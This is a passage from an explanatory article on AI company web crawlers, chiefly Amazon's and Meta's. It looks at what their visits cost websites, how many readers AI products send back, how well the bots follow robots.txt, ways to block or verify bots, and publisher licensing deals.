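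Repeated visits widen the gap between how much a bot fetches and how much a model could learn from. In a hypothetical example, a crawler makes 1,000 requests, and 600 of them return pages that haven't changed since its last visit, so at most 400 bring new material. If the company discards 100 of those as duplicates and uses another 200 only for its search index, at most 100 are left for training. Neither Amazon nor Meta publishes the real numbers.

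A company that sends few AI bots may still train on a lot of web content. It can use copies it made years ago or buy pages from other companies that crawl the web.

A company can also change how it uses its copies of web pages without changing how it crawls. In October 2026, Meta removed training from a clause about crawling in its upcoming Commercial Terms, according to *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl* (Southern, 2026). The clause still lets Meta crawl websites connected with its business users. Those businesses could see just as many visits from Meta in their logs, whatever it does with the pages.

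## What do the visits cost websites, and what do they bring back?

James Rosewell of 51Degrees told MediaPost that publishers pay for the bandwidth AI bots use, then lose readers to AI products that answer people's questions directly. His company's study counted visits, so it can't test either part of that claim. 51Degrees has published no figures for what the visits cost or how many readers its clients lost.

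### Why a bot's visit can cost more than a reader's

Many websites keep a cache, a store of ready-made copies of pages. If 10,000 people open the same news story, the server builds the page once and the cache supplies nearly all the copies. A page that nobody has opened for months usually isn't in the cache, so the server has to fetch the text from a database and rebuild the page.

Most readers want the same few pages, but a crawler works through a whole site, including pages that hardly anyone opens. It therefore makes more requests for pages that aren't in the cache.

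The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has measured the difference. Its caches sit in data centres around the world, and an article that isn't in the nearest one may have to come from a core data centre, as the Foundation explained in a text that The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted. Bots caused at least 65% of the most expensive traffic but made only about 35% of all pageviews. A bot's pageview therefore produced about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's:

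(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) = 3.4

These figures cover every kind of bot. The Foundation noticed the pattern because most of the expensive traffic didn't run JavaScript, which browsers normally do. That test can't distinguish AI bots from search crawlers, or Amazon's bots from anyone else's.

Crowds of human readers are easier to serve than bots. In slides for an IETF meeting, Wikimedia reports that its network handles about 25 billion pageviews a month and can withstand sudden rushes, such as the one when Pope Leo XIV was announced in May 2025. The cache can serve most of the people who open the same article, though it needs a new copy whenever someone edits the page.

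Fastly found an even larger gap in 2026. On its network, 51% of AI requests had to go to the website's own server, compared with fewer than 9% of human requests, according to TechRadar's *AI traffic is fundamentally changing how the Internet operates*. At those rates, if a site received 100 requests from AI bots and 900 from people, 51 of the AI requests and at most 81 of the human ones would reach its server. The bots would make 10% of all requests but at least about 39% of those the server had to handle.

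Fastly attributes this to AI systems requesting fresher information. It also notes that crawlers, which make 85% of AI requests, run continuously and may add relatively little strain. Amazonbot may be an exception, because its traffic can stay heavy throughout a collection pass and then stop.

### What website owners have reported

Nick Gray runs PatronView, a database of American museum donors with 1.5 million pages. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a week in August when his server sent 1.28 million full pages, while his visitor statistics recorded 5,977 human pageviews. Amazon's AI search crawler, Amzn-SearchBot, read 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the whole site in 13 days. Gray says it had never sent him a visitor.

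Visits like these wouldn't be part of Amazonbot's 4.1% in 51Degrees' data.

Gray normally pays about $90 a month to run the site, PPC Land reports. During one period of heavy scraping, the bill rose by roughly 500%, which would make it about $540. PPC Land doesn't attribute that increase to Amazon, and other bots put far more load on the site than Amazon's do. On 22 April, the site received 3.6 million requests, nearly all from addresses in China. Gray's cache answers most bot requests with little processing, so he regards the traffic as a nuisance, but he thinks it would threaten the site's existence if he paid for every second of processor time.

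Amazon's crawler caused more serious trouble for the software developer Xe Iaso in early 2025, when its traffic repeatedly overwhelmed the server where Iaso stored code and took it offline, according to Ars Technica's *Open source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic, forcing blocks on entire* (2025). Iaso eventually moved the server behind a VPN, a private network that outsiders can't enter.

Amazon may not have sent all of that traffic. Iaso found that the crawlers used false user agents and constantly changing home internet addresses. In the online discussion that xena posted as *Amazonbot is finally respecting robots.txt*, one participant reported losing 750 GiB of traffic in a month to a bot identified as Amazonbot, but pointed out that the name could be false.

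Code servers are especially exposed because they can show every past change to a program as a separate page. Kernel.org, which hosts the code of the Linux operating system, receives about six million requests a day for such pages, according to Linuxiac's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*. A filter stops about two-thirds of these requests. Building pages for the rest keeps 14 to 16 of the project's 90 processor cores busy at all times.

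Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026) compares this with the work Kernel.org does for its intended users. Serving programmers who download complete copies of the code takes about ten processor cores, and serving people who browse it on the website takes about 2.5. Scrapers use more than both groups combined. Willison (2026) worries that the same could happen to websites built with his publishing tool, Datasette, because they also have huge numbers of pages to crawl.

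Kernel.org's figures show how much work scrapers can cause, but not who sends them. An administrator who posts as monsieuricon says the bots look and act like real browsers, so even the number of bot requests is an estimate. He describes the load as constant background work that doesn't overwhelm the systems.

Smaller servers have less spare capacity to handle crawlers. *Why you can't access my git frontend* (dec05eba, 2026) describes a code server that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. AI crawlers pushed its processor use from 5% of one core to 100% of all cores, and pages that had loaded in milliseconds took up to 30 seconds. The owner says Meta's AI crawler identifies itself honestly, but doesn't say how much of the load it caused.

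### What one crawler could cost in a month

In one week in June, Anthropic's search crawler read 420,680 of PatronView's pages and received 4.63 gigabytes of data, or about 11 kilobytes per page. At 117,000 pages a day, Amazon's crawler would read 3.51 million pages in 30 days. If those pages were the same size, it would receive 38.6 gigabytes.

Suppose the host charges $0.10 per gigabyte of data and $0.05 for an hour of one processor core. Both prices are assumptions. If the cache supplies every page, the crawler costs:

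38.6 × $0.10 = $3.86 a month

The cost is higher if the server has to build each page. Kernel.org's figures suggest how long that might take. About two million requests a day get past its filter and keep at least 14 cores busy:

14 cores × 86,400 seconds ÷ 2 million pages = 0.6 seconds per page

At that speed, 3.51 million pages would take 585 hours of processor time and cost $29.25. The cost would be much higher if the crawler downloaded large files instead of pages.

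| What the crawler requests 3.51 million times | Data | Processor time | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-kilobyte pages from a cache | $4 | Almost nothing | $4 |
| 11-kilobyte pages that the server builds each time | $4 | $29 | $33 |
| 2-megabyte files from a cache | $702 | Almost nothing | $702 |

For a site that normally costs $90 a month, $4 is trivial and $33 is noticeable. A $702 charge could force the owner to close the site or move it to a cheaper host.

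A crawler can make readers wait longer for every page even if the owner pays a fixed monthly fee and sees no extra charge. The crawler in the second row uses 585 of the 720 hours a processor core has in a 30-day month, so it would keep a single-core server busy 81% of the time. Ten such crawlers would need about eight cores.

The table also leaves out the time site owners spend dealing with bots. Gray spent a year fighting them, and Arvid Kahl, who runs the podcast database Podscan, replied that most of his own operational work is now keeping bots from overwhelming his servers.

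Rosewell is therefore right that bots impose a cost, though bandwidth is often the smaller part of it. The cost depends more on what a bot requests and whether a cache can serve it than on the number of visits. Without that information, nobody can work out how much Amazon's and Meta's 7% of all visits cost websites.

### Do the bots take readers away?

The other part of Rosewell's claim combines three events that can happen separately. Suppose a crawler copies a recipe on Monday. On Friday, someone asks an AI assistant how long to roast a chicken, gets the answer and never opens the recipe site. The site's log records Monday's request but not Friday's exchange. That same month, the site may get fewer visitors from search engines because of AI summaries, a lower ranking or less interest in the dish.

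51Degrees measured only crawling. A company can crawl heavily without taking readers from websites, for example if it uses the pages to train a model that never answers questions about them, and another can take many readers with modest crawling. The study also left out the crawler that supplies Google's AI summaries, which appear above the search results that send publishers much of their traffic.

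Publishers appear to be losing search traffic. Cloudflare found that Google sent a group of news sites 9% fewer visits in March 2025 than in January, and 15% fewer in April. The fall coincided with Google's expansion of its AI summaries. Benjamin reports that British digital publishers' revenue fell by 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026, a drop the AOP linked to the loss of search traffic.

Across about 400 publishers' sites, TollBit recorded 9.4% fewer page requests from people in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, and more from AI bots, according to Buttle (2025), in *AI bots appear to be replacing human traffic on publisher websites*. The figures show that the two trends coincided, but not that one caused the other, so they don't fully support the title. Some readers may have turned to AI products, but people also read less news in some seasons.

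Akamai considers fetchers the bots most closely connected with lost clicks. Amazon and Meta make very few declared fetches, but their assistants may also answer from pages collected earlier. Nobody has published an estimate of how many readers websites lose to those answers.

AI answers plausibly reduce publishers' traffic, and the evidence is strongest for Google. 51Degrees' ranking of bots doesn't measure how many readers each company takes from publishers.

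### How many pages do bots fetch for each visitor they send?

A crawl-to-refer ratio is the number of pages a company's bots fetch from websites, divided by the number of human visits the company sends back. Cloudflare introduced the measure in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. Cloudflare identifies the human visits by the Referer header, which a browser sends to show the page where the person clicked a link.

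A company's ratio falls if it crawls less or sends more visitors. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) collected the latest monthly figures from Cloudflare:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio of crawls to visitors sent fell by 99% in nine months. SEOmator attributes the drop to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, sending more people to websites. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than the number of visitors it sent. Google's ratio hardly changed because its list of search results still brings many clicks.

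OpenAI's October figure is misleading. Links in ChatGPT largely stopped sending a Referer header that month, so Cloudflare could no longer recognise most visits from ChatGPT. SEOmator could still count these visits on its own website because ChatGPT also tags its links. They rose 48% between September and October, even as OpenAI's ratio more than doubled.

All these ratios may be too high because, as PPC Land explains, visits from AI companies' phone and desktop apps often have no Referer header, so they aren't counted as referrals. The ratio also combines all of a company's bots, including training crawlers, which aren't designed to send visitors anywhere.

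#### Amazon and Meta

SEOmator's tables have no ratio for Amazon or Meta. Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, returned no referrals in the first quarter of 2026, according to a TinyFish newsletter citing Cloudflare data. SEOmator says that Meta has no product that sends visitors to websites, but this is too sweeping, since meta-webindexer is meant to help Meta AI link to its sources. No source gives the number of people who click those links.

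The only figure for Amazon comes from PatronView, a database of museum donors, where Amzn-SearchBot read 117,000 pages a day and sent no visitors, so a ratio of pages to visitors can't be calculated. The result may not apply to other kinds of website. The crawler serves Alexa, which often answers aloud, and Rufus, and neither is a likely source of visitors to a donor database.

#### One website can differ greatly from the average

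Gray also calculated that Googlebot read 46 pages on PatronView for each visitor Google sent, and that Bingbot read 406 for each visitor from Bing. Other figures in the same account, 158,610 pages and 680 visitors, give a Bingbot ratio of 233. In a week in June, by Gray's count, Anthropic's search crawler read about 35,000 pages per visitor, nearly three times Anthropic's average on Cloudflare's network in May and about 18 times its average in July.

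The 35,000 figure is based on only 12 visitors. PPC Land connects them with Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher, so some may have been automated page loads rather than people.

News sites tend to have lower ratios than websites overall. In the first week of August 2025, OpenAI's ratio was 152 for news sites and 887 overall, and Anthropic's was 2,500 for news sites and nearly 50,000 overall, according to Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025).

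A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a high cost. Anthropic's crawler took 4.63 gigabytes from PatronView that week, or 0.39 gigabytes for each of the 12 visitors. At $0.10 per gigabyte, each visitor cost Gray about four cents. If his server had needed 0.6 seconds to build every page, each visitor would have cost about 33 cents. Whether that is too much depends on what a visitor is worth to the site.

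### How many visitors do AI products send?

AI products send a small share of most websites' visitors. Similarweb, which sells estimates of web traffic, put the share at 0.52% for 1,000 of the most popular sites in September 2026, according to *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI* (locaihost_data, 2026). Ordinary search results sent 28 times as many.

Government sites received 1.10% of their visits from AI chatbots, while news sites received only 0.28%. News publishers, who complain most about AI bots, get a smaller share of their visits from chatbots than the average site does. Google.com received 37% of all visits from chatbots.

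Amazon's and Meta's assistants contribute little of this traffic. Similarweb ranked the chatbots that sent visitors to 793 of the sites. ChatGPT ranked first for 718 sites, Gemini for 41, Claude for 14 and Perplexity for 13, so an Amazon or Meta product could have ranked first for at most seven.

Cloudflare uses a slightly different measure, each source's share of all visits sent by search engines and AI chatbots. TechnologyChecker (2026) reports that in May 2026, Google sent 87.63% of those visits and all the chatbots combined sent 0.29%.

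Visits from AI products are growing quickly from this low level. American retail sites received nearly five times as many in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, a 393% increase, according to Adobe figures in Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026). At that rate, the share of a shop's visits that came from AI products would have risen from 0.2% to about 1% if its total visits stayed level.

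### Why a website might want the bots

A website can benefit from an AI answer even if nobody clicks a link. Someone who asks an AI to recommend a tent may see a brand, search for its name the next day and buy from its website. The visit would appear to come from a search engine, so the crawl-to-refer ratio would not count it as a referral from AI.

A June 2026 Similarweb report supports this idea. Brands that AI products recommended had 2.5 times more site visits, and most of the resulting traffic came through searches for the brand's name (Southern, 2026, *AI-Recommended Brands Saw 2.5x More Site Visits*). The visitors also spent more time or effort on the sites, which Similarweb calls deeper engagement.

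The recommendation may not have caused all of those visits, because AI products are more likely to recommend well-known brands, which attract more visitors anyway. Similarweb also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells data to companies that want to be easier to find online. The claim that AI sends visitors who buy more needs sales figures to support it, since visitors can engage more with a site without spending more.

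Researchers at Rutgers Business School and The Wharton School studied news publishers that blocked AI crawlers. The publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The researchers attributed this mainly to the publishers' names appearing less in AI answers, and less to the loss of direct clicks. An earlier version of the work estimated a loss of 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method and the sites chosen. The research covers AI crawlers in general, so it doesn't show what a publisher would lose by blocking only Amazon's or Meta's.

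Known Agents advises most site owners not to block Amazon's search crawler, because blocking it removes their pages from Amazon's AI search results and may end any visits from those results. Gray reached the opposite conclusion for PatronView after receiving no visitors.

Both decisions can make sense, because websites earn money in different ways. A tent maker gains if Rufus recommends its tent and the customer buys it on Amazon, even if the customer never visits the maker's website. PPC Land reports that Rufus had generated nearly $12 billion in additional yearly sales for Amazon by March 2026, so such sellers could gain a lot. But a news site that relies on advertising earns nothing from an answer unless the reader opens the page.

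## Can a website keep these bots out?

A site owner can ask a bot to stay away in robots.txt, or set up the server or network to refuse its requests. A robots.txt request appears to work well against Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent, but most leading sites haven't made one.

### How many sites refuse the bots?

Of the 1,000 leading websites that Known Agents checks, 17.8% refuse Amazonbot and 19.9% refuse Meta-ExternalAgent. The most refused bot is Common Crawl's CCBot, at 25.6%, followed by ByteDance's Bytespider at 24.2% and OpenAI's GPTBot at 22.9%.

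Amazonbot's refusal rate has risen quickly. In November 2025 it was only 11%, according to Known Agents' *AI & Bot Traffic Trends* (2025). Amazon's AI search crawler, Amzn-SearchBot, is less well known, and Known Agents finds that only 9% of top sites refuse it. Amazon treats the settings for its bots separately, so a rule for Amazonbot doesn't cover the others. An owner who wants to refuse the main AI bots of both companies has to name each one:

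```
User-agent: Amazonbot
User-agent: Amzn-SearchBot
User-agent: Amzn-User
User-agent: meta-externalagent
User-agent: meta-webindexer
Disallow: /
```

The last line applies to all five names above it, though Amazon says Amzn-User may not follow every rule.

Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to well-behaved AI crawlers, according to *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* by the web scraping company Zyte. That is higher than Amazonbot's 17.8%, but it may include sites that refuse only GPTBot, which wouldn't count towards the Amazonbot figure. Many sites have a rule for all crawlers instead of naming any. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found a valid robots.txt file on 75.8% of 11,100 landing pages, but only 30.7% named specific bots.

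Brooker also reports that publishers refuse about 21% of known AI scraper bots overall. Adweek and The San Diego Tribune refuse every AI bot that Known Agents tracks, while Semafor, CBS News and Digital Spy refuse only 2%.

That measure gives a rarely seen bot the same weight as Amazonbot, so a publisher with low coverage may still be refusing the busiest bots. If there were 100 AI bots, a publisher that refused only Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent would have 2% coverage, yet those two bots made 63% of the AI bot sessions in 51Degrees' data for 29 May. Another publisher could refuse the other 98 bots and still receive most of the AI visits.

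Some people, such as artists whose portfolios are on a hosting service, may not be able to edit that service's robots.txt file.

### Does asking work?

Known Agents estimates how much less a bot visits a site that refuses it. It first works out what share of pageviews the bot makes on sites that allow it, and uses this share to predict how many pages the bot would have read on a site that refuses it. It then compares the prediction with the number of pages the bot did read:

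S = 100 × max(0, 1 − O/E)

S is the score, E is the expected number of pageviews and O is the observed number. The "max" keeps the score from falling below zero if a bot reads more pages than expected.

Suppose a bot makes 2% of pageviews on sites that allow it. A site that refuses the bot has 10,000 pageviews, so E is 200. If the bot reads ten pages there anyway, the score is:

100 × (1 − 10/200) = 95

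Known Agents publishes a bot's score only if it has enough traffic from several sites, some that allow the bot and some that refuse it, on at least 14 of the last 28 days. If Known Agents can check the bot's identity, it counts only verified visits, so impostors using the bot's name don't lower the score.

| Bots | Score |
|---|---|
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 99.7% |
| Amazonbot, 30 October 2026 | 98.8% |
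| All bots with a score | 93.1% |
| AI scrapers and data providers | 90.9% |
| CCBot | 89.2% |
| facebookexternalhit | 85.8% |
| DeepSeekBot | 78.4% |

Amazonbot's score comes from Known Agents, which says in its directory that the bot follows the rules "98.8% of the time". That wording is misleading because the formula measures a reduction in traffic. A score of 98.8% means Amazonbot read 1.2% of the expected number of pages on sites that refused it.

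If these scores also applied to sessions on the sites 51Degrees monitors, and all of those sites refused both bots, Amazonbot's share of all visits would fall from 4.1% to about 0.05%, and Meta-ExternalAgent's from 2.9% to about 0.01%.

#### What the score can't show

The prediction assumes that, without the rule, a bot would have read the sites that refuse it at the same rate as the sites that allow it. In the example above, suppose the bot would have read only ten of the refusing site's pages anyway, because the site had little content of use to it. The rule would then have had no effect, but the score would still be 95. If the bot would instead have read 400 pages, the rule cut its visits by 97.5%, and the score is too low.

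Sites may also combine a robots.txt rule with a network-level block. If the network stops a bot before Known Agents can record its visit, the bot could get a high score without obeying robots.txt. Known Agents acknowledges that the score measures outcomes and doesn't show what caused them.

The averages also need careful reading because they count every bot equally. Known Agents' score for AI scrapers and data providers fell from 95.6% when Brooker reported it in September 2026 to 90.9% in the later figures. A few obscure bots with poor scores could have caused the drop, even if the large crawlers behaved as before.

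#### Amazonbot's change in June 2026

Amazonbot's score reflects its behaviour in the autumn, months after the 51Degrees study ended. In between, Amazon changed how site owners control the bot. In an email quoted in xena's discussion, it told them that from 15 June 2026 it would manage their crawl preferences for Amazonbot "solely through the industry-standard directives".

The discussion's title, *Amazonbot is finally respecting robots.txt*, implies that the bot had ignored the file until then. That claim isn't in the quoted sentence, though the sentence suggests that Amazon had previously used some other method as well. One participant complained that Amazonbot had been scraping a weather website "to no end", including sections that robots.txt disallowed. Another had similar trouble but had heard that the bot might not be the real Amazonbot.

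These comments are too few to show how often Amazonbot ignored robots.txt during the study year. If it often did, some of the 4.1% of visits it made were to sites that had refused it, and its share may have fallen since June. Visit counts from the same sites before and after 15 June would show whether its share fell, but 51Degrees hasn't published any.

### Why do other counts look worse?

AI bots bypassed or ignored robots.txt in more than 1.9 billion of the more than 22 billion scrapes TollBit recorded in the first half of 2026, or about 8.6%. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share at 13.26% for the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%.

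TollBit calculates these percentages by dividing the forbidden scrapes by all AI scrapes, including those on sites that allow the bots. The percentages therefore depend on how many sites forbid the bots, so their rise during 2025 and later fall don't necessarily mean that bots became much less compliant and then improved.

Suppose bots would make 100 scrapes on each of ten equally popular sites if no site refused them. Refusing the bots cuts a site's scrapes to ten, so Known Agents' score is always 90.

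| Sites that refuse the bots | Forbidden scrapes | Allowed scrapes | Forbidden share of all scrapes | Known Agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 800 | 2.4% | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 500 | 9.1% | 90 |
| 8 | 80 | 200 | 28.6% | 90 |

The forbidden share rises from 2.4% to 28.6% even though the bots respond to a refusal in the same way each time. TollBit's publishers have more reason than most site owners to refuse AI bots, since they joined a service that helps them charge for access. A high forbidden share on their sites is consistent with a high score from Known Agents.

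TollBit may also have changed its list of publishers or its definitions between the two figures, so the drop from 30% to 8.6% is weak evidence that bots became more compliant.

#### One request or thousands

Known Agents and TollBit appear to disagree about YouBot, which belongs to the AI search company You.com. Known Agents gives it a score of 100.0%, while TollBit found that it reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused it, according to PPC Land (2026).

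Both results could be correct. Suppose YouBot would normally read 5,000 pages on a site, but reads only one after the site refuses it. Known Agents would give it a score of 99.98%, which rounds to 100.0%. TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, so it would list the same site as one where YouBot broke the rules. Known Agents' score is more useful to an owner who wants less bot traffic, and TollBit's measure is more useful to one who wants bots kept off a particular page.

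Amazon's bots may use a saved copy of robots.txt, so a request made soon after an owner adds a rule could also count as a bypass, even if Amazon later obeys the rule.

#### Visits that start with a person's question

Many of the bypasses come from fetchers. Digiday reports that 42% of scrapes by OpenAI's ChatGPT-User in the fourth quarter of 2025 were on sites that had explicitly refused it. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person's question triggers the visit. In December 2025, it removed a statement that the bot complied with the file. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetcher, while Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

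TollBit counts these visits as bypasses regardless of the operator's policy, so its figures measure how often bots read pages against the owners' wishes rather than how often companies broke their own rules.

A fetcher can also have few bypasses because few sites refuse it. PPC Land reports that, in TollBit's data, only 9% of European sites refuse Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

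Amazon and Meta make similar exceptions, but their fetchers made very few of the fetcher visits on Known Agents' sites, so the exceptions probably matter much less for those two companies than for OpenAI now.

#### Experiments with robots.txt

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change a site's rules and compare how the same bots behave before and after. University researchers did this for 40 days with 130 bots that declared their names. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some groups, including AI search crawlers, rarely read robots.txt.

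A crawler that rarely reads robots.txt may still obey it, since the operator may keep a saved copy. But a crawler that never gets a copy can follow the rules only by chance. The lower compliance with strict rules matters more to a site owner who wants to keep a bot out completely, because a ban from the whole site is the strictest rule the file can express.

#### Bots that nobody recognises

All of these measurements depend on recognising the bot. If a site refuses GPTBot and GPTBot stops visiting, the score is 100%, even if a disguised program then copies the same pages for an AI developer.

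The high scores for Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent therefore suggest only that the two declared bots mostly stay away when asked. The scores can't show whether Amazon or Meta gets the content in some other way.

Amazon ran into this limit of robots.txt on its own website. In September 2026 it wanted to keep out Meta's AI assistant, Muse, but there was no user agent to name in robots.txt. Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead, according to Manic (2026) in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

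### Blocking at the server or network

An owner who doesn't want to rely on a bot's cooperation can refuse its requests. These three lines do this on a server that runs Apache's software, and DataDome gives a similar rule:

```
RewriteEngine On
RewriteCond %{HTTP_USER_AGENT} Amazonbot [NC]
RewriteRule !^robots\.txt$ - [F]
```

The first line turns on Apache's rule-based request handling. The second selects requests whose user agent contains "Amazonbot", regardless of capitalization. The third refuses those requests with status code 403 ("forbidden"), unless they are for robots.txt.

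The exception for robots.txt matters because Amazon's bots behave as if a site had no rules when they can't fetch the file. If the server refused that request too, Amazonbot might never read the rule barring it and could keep requesting pages.

This kind of block turns away almost no human readers, because people's browsers don't use the name Amazonbot. It also stops impostors that use the name. But the server still has to answer each request, if only with a short refusal.

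A content delivery network can refuse a bot before its request reaches the server. It can also check a visitor's IP address and compare the visitor's behaviour with visits to many other sites. Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that it would let customers set separate rules for search bots, training bots and bots that act for a person in real time. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare planned to block the last two by default on pages with advertisements, for sites that joined from 15 September. Cloudflare argues that the owner of such a page wants a person to see it.

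Few popular sites have strong protection against bots. DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in showing that sites need more. The test also doesn't show how many site owners wanted to keep bots out.

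#### PatronView's experience

Nick Gray's donor database, PatronView, refused 46,729 requests in 24 hours under his newest blocking rules, and 43,150 of them (92%) came from Amazon's crawler, according to *PatronView blocked Amazon's AI crawler after 117,000 page reads a day*, by the marketing agency Relevant Audience. The crawler gave its name, so a simple rule could find it.

Visitors that gave no bot name were harder to block. The April surge of 3.6 million requests came from 361,844 IP addresses, about ten requests from each, so blocking the busiest addresses would have achieved little. Gray instead blocked all of China, and later Vietnam and Singapore. This also shut out people in those countries who wanted to look up American museum donors. That may be a small loss for a site about American museums, but an online shop or an international newspaper could lose many customers.

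Gray also used challenges, which are short tests that a visitor's browser must pass before it receives the page. In 48 hours, Cloudflare issued 106,437 challenges on his site, and visitors solved 252 of them, or 0.24%. In another period, they solved 552 of 63,969, or 0.86%.

The low rates suggest that most of the challenged visitors were bots, but they don't show how many people the challenges turned away. A person who sees the test and closes the page leaves the same record as a bot that fails it.

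#### The cost in human readers

Blocking has a bigger downside when the filter has to guess which visitors are people. For example, a site might get 95,000 human visits a day and 5,000 visits from bots that look like people. The filter's accuracy in this example is invented.

| Filter | Bot visits stopped | Human visits stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mild: stops 90% of these bots and 1% of people | 4,500 | 950 |
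| Strict: stops 98% of these bots and 5% of people | 4,900 | 4,750 |

The strict filter blocks 400 more bot visits, but also 3,800 more human ones. Even a small error rate affects many readers because people make most of the visits. An owner whose server is about to fail might accept that loss, but a newspaper that depends on advertising probably wouldn't, especially if the extra 400 bot visits cost it only a few cents.

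Rosewell admitted to Brooker, against his own commercial interest, that there is "no technical solution that can stop the bots entirely". This is plausible partly because a filter strict enough to catch every disguised bot would also block a great many people.

Blocking AI crawlers doesn't necessarily keep a site out of AI answers. PPC Land cites an analysis in which sites that blocked them still appeared among the sources AI products cited. An AI company may have copied the pages before the block, or found the same information elsewhere.

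### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a method by which a bot can prove who runs it. It uses digital signatures, and a visit takes four steps:

1. The bot's operator creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. Before requesting a page, the bot uses the secret key to calculate a signature. The calculation includes the name of the website and the time at which the signature expires.
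3. The bot sends the signature with its request and says where to find the published key.
4. The website, or the network in front of it, uses the published key to check the signature.

A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. A signature copied from an earlier visit works only for the website it names, and it soon expires. The method also works when an operator changes its IP addresses or rents computers that other companies use too, while lists of addresses cause trouble in both cases.

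Known Agents reported in November 2025 that many AI agents had begun to adopt the method after a push by Cloudflare, and that site owners could use it to recognise real visits from ChatGPT-User. It says signatures make it impossible for bad bots to pass for good ones, but this is true only if the website checks the signatures and rejects unsigned requests that use a good bot's name. The owner also needs to know that the bot's operator signs every request, or the site may reject the real bot.

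Signatures are most useful to owners who want to admit some bots. They could admit ChatGPT-User because it may bring readers, and refuse every unsigned program that uses its name. Owners can't use signatures to detect a bot that pretends to be a person, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests this way. They also can't use them to learn what a company does with a page after the visit.

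### Why Google's crawler is a special case

A publisher can block Amazonbot or Meta-ExternalAgent without losing its place in Google's search results. Blocking Googlebot is far riskier, because Google sends websites most of their visits from search engines. Googlebot also collects pages for Google's AI Overviews, so a publisher that wanted to stay out of those summaries had no separate crawler to block.

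Googlebot's requests to publishers' sites rose after Google rolled out AI Overviews widely in October 2024, according to Press Gazette, so Google may be fetching pages to write these summaries as well as to build its search index.

The Google-Extended setting in robots.txt lets a site refuse some AI uses of its pages, including training, but doesn't remove the site from AI Overviews.

Cloudflare's new settings put pressure on Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI training. Under the plan announced in July, a customer who blocks training also blocks crawlers that combine it with search, and Cloudflare names Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as examples. Site owners can opt out, and those who depend on Google for readers have a strong reason to.

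#### The UK rule

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) instead regulated what Google does with the pages. It had already given Google "strategic market status" in general search, a legal designation that lets the CMA set rules for a powerful company. On 3 June 2026 it used that power to impose its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over how it uses their search content in generative AI, including the ability to keep that content out of features such as AI Overviews. Google must also explain clearly how it uses the content and credit publishers properly when it does. The CMA expects the rule to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals with Google.

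*UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers can opt out of AI search without losing their search ranking, and that Google will extend the controls worldwide. Publishers that opt out may still lose readers if a competitor's article appears in the summary at the top of the page, because some people may click that link instead.

The rule may not reduce bot visits. Googlebot still has to read a page to include it in ordinary search results, so a publisher that opts out could see as many Googlebot requests as before. The rule also applies only to Google, so it gives publishers no new control over Amazon's or Meta's bots.

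Google expected to launch parts of the new control in June 2026, PPC Land reports. Google told the CMA that it could also let publishers choose page by page, but would need the full nine-month implementation period to build this. That period ends in March 2027, counting from the date of the decision.

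## Can websites make AI companies pay?

According to Benjamin, Rosewell sees "a huge licensing revenue opportunity", at least in theory, in the growing number of AI bot visits. His company sells tools for charging bots, so he has a commercial reason to say so. Amazon and Meta pay some large publishers tens of millions of dollars a year, but under negotiated contracts whose known terms don't tie the fee to the number of bot visits.

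A publisher without such a contract can try to charge bots per page, or publish its terms and try to enforce them against the bots' operators. There is much less evidence that either method brings in money.

### Direct licences

In a direct licence, a publisher and an AI company agree on what content the company may use, in which products, for how long and at what price.

Amazon announced its first such agreement with a publisher, the New York Times, in May 2025. Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in To Vima's *Amazon to pay New York Times at least 20 million a year*. The fee equals nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. In 2026 Amazon also signed a deal with Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the fee for Reach depends on how much Amazon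 uses its content.

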